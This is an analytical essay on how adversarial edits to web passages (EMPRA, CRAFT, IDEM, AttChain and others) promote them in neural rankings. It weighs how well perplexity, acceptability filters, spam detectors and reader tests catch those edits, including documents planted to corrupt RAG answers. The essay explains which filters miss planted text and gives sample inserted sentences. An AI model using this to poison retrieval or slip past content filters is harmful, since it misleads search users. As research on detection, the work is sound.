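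Chen and colleagues' stricter thresholds of 0.62 to 0.78 might therefore reverse the order. The order may also be due to chance, because the pass rates differ by only two passages. If we treat the two groups as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 25 percentage points.

EMPRA and AttChain show the same effect on a smaller scale. Both have a mean acceptability of 0.61, but the filter flags 28% of EMPRA's edited passages (nine) and 34% of AttChain's (eleven). Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that AttChain's rewriting leaves subtle patterns that classifiers can identify more easily. That explanation also rests on a difference of two passages.

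### Predictable but badly formed

In the larger set, EMPRA's edits have the lowest perplexity of all, 40.0 compared with 45.1 for the originals, but their mean acceptability is also lower, 0.6 compared with 0.8. If lower perplexity is taken to mean greater fluency, the two measures disagree about whether the edits read better than the originals. The paper rounds these acceptability scores to one decimal place, so the true gap could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, but EMPRA's edits also score below the originals in the smaller sample, 0.61 compared with 0.73.

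An example from *Led to Mislead* shows how the measures can disagree. The query is "learn how to fill out income tax return", and the passage is about the tax status of people who work for a congregation. EMPRA's edit adds a string of words that starts in lower case, mentions Form 1040 again and breaks off after "Learn how to do U.S." The acceptability score falls from 0.87 to 0.70. The paper gives no perplexity for this passage, but much of the added text repeats words already in the passage, which tends to lower perplexity.

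EMPRA also adds more text than the other insertion methods (about 30 tokens per passage, compared with fewer than 12 for IDEM), so predictable additions lower its average further.

The grammar checker LanguageTool finds 4.0 mistakes per passage in EMPRA's edits and 2.2 in the originals, but its quality score is 0.7 for both.

In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues write that IDEM and EMPRA suffer "moderate fluency losses" compared with CRAFT. But they define fluency as perplexity, and EMPRA has better perplexity than either version of CRAFT. The claim makes sense only if "fluency" here means acceptability or grammar. The same team's earlier paper introducing EMPRA presented nearly the same acceptability score as a sign that the edits resemble the originals.

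Perplexity can also rise without any loss of acceptability. To train CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues built a set of 10,000 edited passages, 5,000 originally from the bottom of the list and 5,000 from ranks 51 to 100. In the bottom group, average perplexity rose from 51.4 to 67.4, while mean acceptability stayed at 0.72. In the other group, perplexity rose less, from 37.3 to 42.4, and acceptability fell from 0.78 to 0.77. Because these groups are so large, this disagreement is much less likely to be due to chance than the ones based on 32 passages.

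The difference between the two groups suggests why the measures disagree. A passage at the bottom of the list usually has little to do with the query, so adding a sentence about the query changes the subject. A language model assigns the new words low probability, which raises perplexity, even though the sentence is well formed. In this case, perplexity reflects how poorly the sentence fits its surroundings, which an acceptability classifier largely doesn't measure.

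GPT-4's rewrites fit the same pattern for a different reason. Their perplexity is one and a half times that of the originals, and they are also harder to read by the Dale–Chall formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from sentence length and the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. For passages at ranks 51 to 100, the estimate rises from grade 9.8 to 11.0. Unusual words raise both perplexity and the grade estimate without causing grammatical errors.

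Passages can also differ in how much their perplexity varies, which a mean does not show. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies documents planted to spoil the answers of retrieval-augmented generation systems. On one collection of questions, the clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, compared with 12.2 and 2.1 for the planted ones. A filter that flags high perplexity would catch unusual clean passages and miss the planted ones. On a collection of finance texts, such a filter missed every planted document, and flagging low perplexity instead would have removed some of the most reliable clean passages.

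The narrow spread might still help a defender who can examine many documents at once. A single passage with a perplexity of 12 is unremarkable, but a few hundred from the same source with perplexities between 10 and 14 would be worth a closer look.

### Well formed but full of query words

AttChain's version of the tax passage scores 0.88 for acceptability, slightly above the original's 0.87. As a group, though, AttChain's edits get flagged as spam unusually often.

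Bigdeli and colleagues ran the OSD spam detector on 100 targets, half from ranks 51 to 100 and half from the bottom of the list. The detector flagged about as many of CRAFT's edits as it did originals. It flagged IDEM's edits more often, and EMPRA's and AttChain's most often. The paper shows the counts only in a chart.

The text added to AttChain's tax passage shows why the two measures could disagree. One sentence mentions filing an income tax return for a minor, then says "there are two ways you file an income tax return for a minor child". The grammar is mostly correct, so little in the sentence would lower its score from the acceptability classifier, but the spam score can rise each time "income", "tax" or "return" occurs.

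The comparison's weakness is that it sets one passage against a group. The passage's score of 0.88 is far above AttChain's mean of 0.6, and the paper gives no spam score for it. At group level, the two detectors mostly agree. Bigdeli and colleagues report that EMPRA and AttChain also have substantially lower pass rates on the acceptability filter than CRAFT. The example shows that a passage can be well formed and still repeat the query, but it doesn't show that AttChain's edits generally pass one filter and fail the other. The 2023 benchmark, where the spam score and the acceptability filter ranked the editing methods in nearly opposite orders, is much better evidence of that disagreement.

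IDEM's version of the same passage adds the sentence "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return." This is circular and uninformative, but the passage scores 0.89, higher than the original and level with CRAFT's version.

Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the flags on EMPRA and AttChain to heavier insertions. But IDEM draws more flags than CRAFT, even though IDEM adds fewer than 12 tokens per passage and CRAFT adds about 20, so length can't be the whole explanation. The choice of added words and how often they repeat probably matter more than their number.

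The thresholds are also hard to interpret. Bigdeli and colleagues tested values from 0.40 to 0.70 and write that higher thresholds would wrongly flag original passages. If a higher score means more spam, raising the threshold should flag fewer passages, so their scale probably runs in the opposite direction from the one in earlier papers. Their 0.40 therefore can't be compared with the 0.14 or 0.16 that Chen and colleagues used.

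### Three reader tests of a nonsense prefix

The largest disagreement in the original EMPRA preprint by Bigdeli and colleagues was between the filter and the readers. The filter flagged 94% of Brittle-BERT's edits, which put a string of mostly meaningless tokens in front of the passage. Yet in the reader test, these passages scored 0.47 for imperceptibility and the originals scored 0.50. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that people could hardly tell passages with a nonsense prefix from the originals.

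The measures may also disagree because the human ratings are unreliable. The annotators judged half of the original passages to be manipulated, and kappa for those passages was 0.29. For Brittle-BERT's edits it was 0.01, so the annotators agreed about as often as they would by chance. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence about the edits.

For the journal version, Bigdeli and colleagues repeated the test with two annotators from outside computer science, one graduate student and one undergraduate. Both had strong English and first completed a training session with written guidelines and a quiz. The training examples were made up and didn't come from any of the editing methods. The annotators then saw unlabeled original and edited passages in random order, and reviewed their answers at the end.

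This time readers judged Brittle-BERT's edited passages "normal" at a rate of 0.16 (about 10 of 64 judgements) and the originals at 0.75 (48 of 64), with kappas of 0.53 and 0.50. The filter's scores were the same as in the preprint, so the filter and readers stopped disagreeing only because the reader test had changed.

In the IDEM paper's 2023 test, Brittle-BERT scored 0.50 and the originals scored 0.69. The gap between them was 0.19 in that test, and 0.03 and 0.59 in the other two. All three tests used the same kind of edit, though not all the same passages. The two acceptability checks, by contrast, passed 6% and 4% of Brittle-BERT's edits.

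Some of the change may be due to the instructions. The 2026 guidelines told annotators to watch for awkward insertions, redundant content and unnatural phrasing. Without such guidance, an annotator might reasonably accept a line of junk at the start of a web passage, because web passages often contain junk. The new ratings are more consistent, but they come from readers who knew which kinds of faults to look for.

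Readers and the filter still disagree in places in the new test. GPT-4's rewrites pass the filter slightly more often than the originals, but readers rated them lower, at 0.66 compared with 0.75. With 64 judgements per row, a gap of 0.09 is well within the margin of error. Bigdeli and colleagues tested the ratings for significance, but they compared GPT-4's rewrites with EMPRA's edits. A comparison with the originals would have been more useful for judging stealth.

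PRADA's word substitutions are more likely to show a real disagreement between the measures. The filter passes 31% of them and 72% of IDEM's edits, yet readers rated the two methods almost equally, at 0.52 and 0.55. One PRADA edit turned "provider" into "purveyor" and "you are taking" into "you are took". Readers may blame such errors on a careless writer or a poor translation, while the classifier was trained on linguists' examples to reject this kind of mistake. But the sample is small, and the true gap in the readers' ratings could be as large as 25 points.

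The same annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5, and these ratings don't always agree with their imperceptibility ratings. They gave GPT-4's rewrites 3.66 for fluency and the originals 3.52, but ranked the originals higher on imperceptibility. Brittle-BERT's edits got 2.83 for fluency, even though the annotators called nearly all of them suspicious. Most of such a passage is the untouched original, so a short string of nonsense lowers its fluency a little but can be enough to convince a reader that someone has tampered with the text.

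### From "it reads well" to "it will pass"

Bigdeli and colleagues write that lower perplexity and better readability make edited passages less likely to be detected. This is a common argument in the field, often with reader ratings as the evidence that the text is fluent. For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The readers judged the passages reliably.
2. The filter measures what the readers judged.
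3. On that filter, edited passages score about as well as originals.
4. The filter's threshold lets originals through.

The first premise was false for the 2024 reader test but is much more plausible for the 2026 one, where the kappas for imperceptibility were between 0.50 and 0.74. The 2026 test still relied on two people and 32 passages per method, the sample size that Wei and colleagues also used in July 2026.

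The second premise holds fairly well for averages. Across the eight editing methods in the EMPRA paper, the rank correlation between the share of their passages that pass the acceptability filter and readers' imperceptibility ratings is 0.90. The correlation with readers' ratings is 0.75 for Grammarly's quality score and 0.44 for perplexity, counting lower perplexity as better. Readers rated GPT-4's rewrites highest, although five of the other seven methods had lower perplexity. Without GPT-4, the correlation for perplexity rises to 0.77, so a single method can change the result considerably when there are only eight.

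These correlations are high partly because Brittle-BERT is so much worse than everything else. They also describe groups, while a filter has to accept or reject single passages. For individual sentences rewritten in another author's style, Thillainathan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between acceptability scores and readers' judgements. An acceptability filter can therefore rank editing methods well without reliably predicting whether a reader would object to a particular passage.

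Whether the third premise holds, that edited text is "as good as the originals", depends on the measure and the method. In the EMPRA paper, none of the eight methods reaches the originals' mean acceptability of 0.73, although GPT-4's rewrites pass the filter's threshold more often than the originals do. EMPRA matches the originals on perplexity but not on acceptability. CRAFT comes closest in the larger set, where its Llama version has the same rounded acceptability score as the originals. The premise is only clear if the score is specified, because the same method can match the originals on one score and not on another.

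The acceptability filter in the EMPRA paper flags 22% of the originals, so an edited passage that is indistinguishable from an original would still have about a one in five chance of being flagged. The argument therefore fails on its fourth premise, even if the first three hold. A search company would probably loosen such a threshold to avoid discarding a fifth of its results. But when Chen and colleagues tuned the acceptability threshold for ranking quality, it ended up at 0.06. At that setting nearly every edited passage passes, including the ones that read badly, so passing depends little on fluency.

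Judging stealth by acceptability scores also assumes that a system has no other filter. In the prenatal-vitamin example, Query+ puts the query, "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", at the start of the passage. The classifier accepts the edited passage because the question is a well-formed sentence, but Bigdeli and colleagues point out that a system could easily find the edit by looking for exact copies of the query.

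A detector's flag is also unreliable evidence that an attack succeeded. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that detectors flagged them while the classifiers those detectors protected usually still gave the right answer.

### A good sentence in the wrong passage

A passage can also score well on a filter and still look wrong to almost any reader. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues give an example for a query about the length of a day on Venus. The original passage is about how many days US offices take to process disability hearings, and was presumably a candidate because it shares words such as "long" and "day" with the query. CRAFT inserted a sentence into this passage saying that a day on Venus is not directly comparable to a day on Earth.

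The sentence and the text around it are grammatical, so a filter based on acceptability could easily let the passage through, but a person reading about disability hearings would notice the planet at once. The paper doesn't report an acceptability score for this passage, so the claim about the filter is an inference from how the classifier works.

Perplexity might do somewhat better, since "Venus" is unexpected in that setting, but the rest of the sentence is predictable from its opening words. A topic check would be more direct, as with the router sentence in the fern passage.

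CRAFT fails when its edit doesn't move a passage far enough up the ranking. Bigdeli and colleagues took 100 failures from ranks 51 to 100 and 100 from the bottom of the ranking, and used a language model to identify what had gone wrong. Its output gave a mismatch of topic as the cause in 24 of the first group and 67 of the second. One passage, about gymnastics, received a sentence about a financial options strategy because both fields use the word "straddle".

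Such cases may be fairly common among the hardest targets. CRAFT's Llama version failed to bring 29.5% of the bottom passages into the top 50. If the sample of 100 is representative, about a fifth of its edits to those passages failed because of a mismatched topic. The acceptability scores in *Led to Mislead* cover every target, including failures, so these passages count towards CRAFT's score of 0.8.

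An inserted sentence can also be on topic but absurd. For the query about prenatal vitamins, IDEM added "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." The edited passage has a perplexity of 18.4, slightly better (lower) than the original's 19.2, and the acceptability classifier in the EMPRA paper classifies it as acceptable.

IDEM's version of the passage even scores 97.2% for logical consistency, a measure that uses a language model to check whether the statements in the original still follow from the edited text. They do because IDEM deleted nothing, and the measure doesn't test whether the added sentence is true or makes sense. AttChain's version has the lowest perplexity of any, 17.3, and the classifier accepts it too, but its logical consistency is only 38.9% because AttChain removed and replaced parts of the original.
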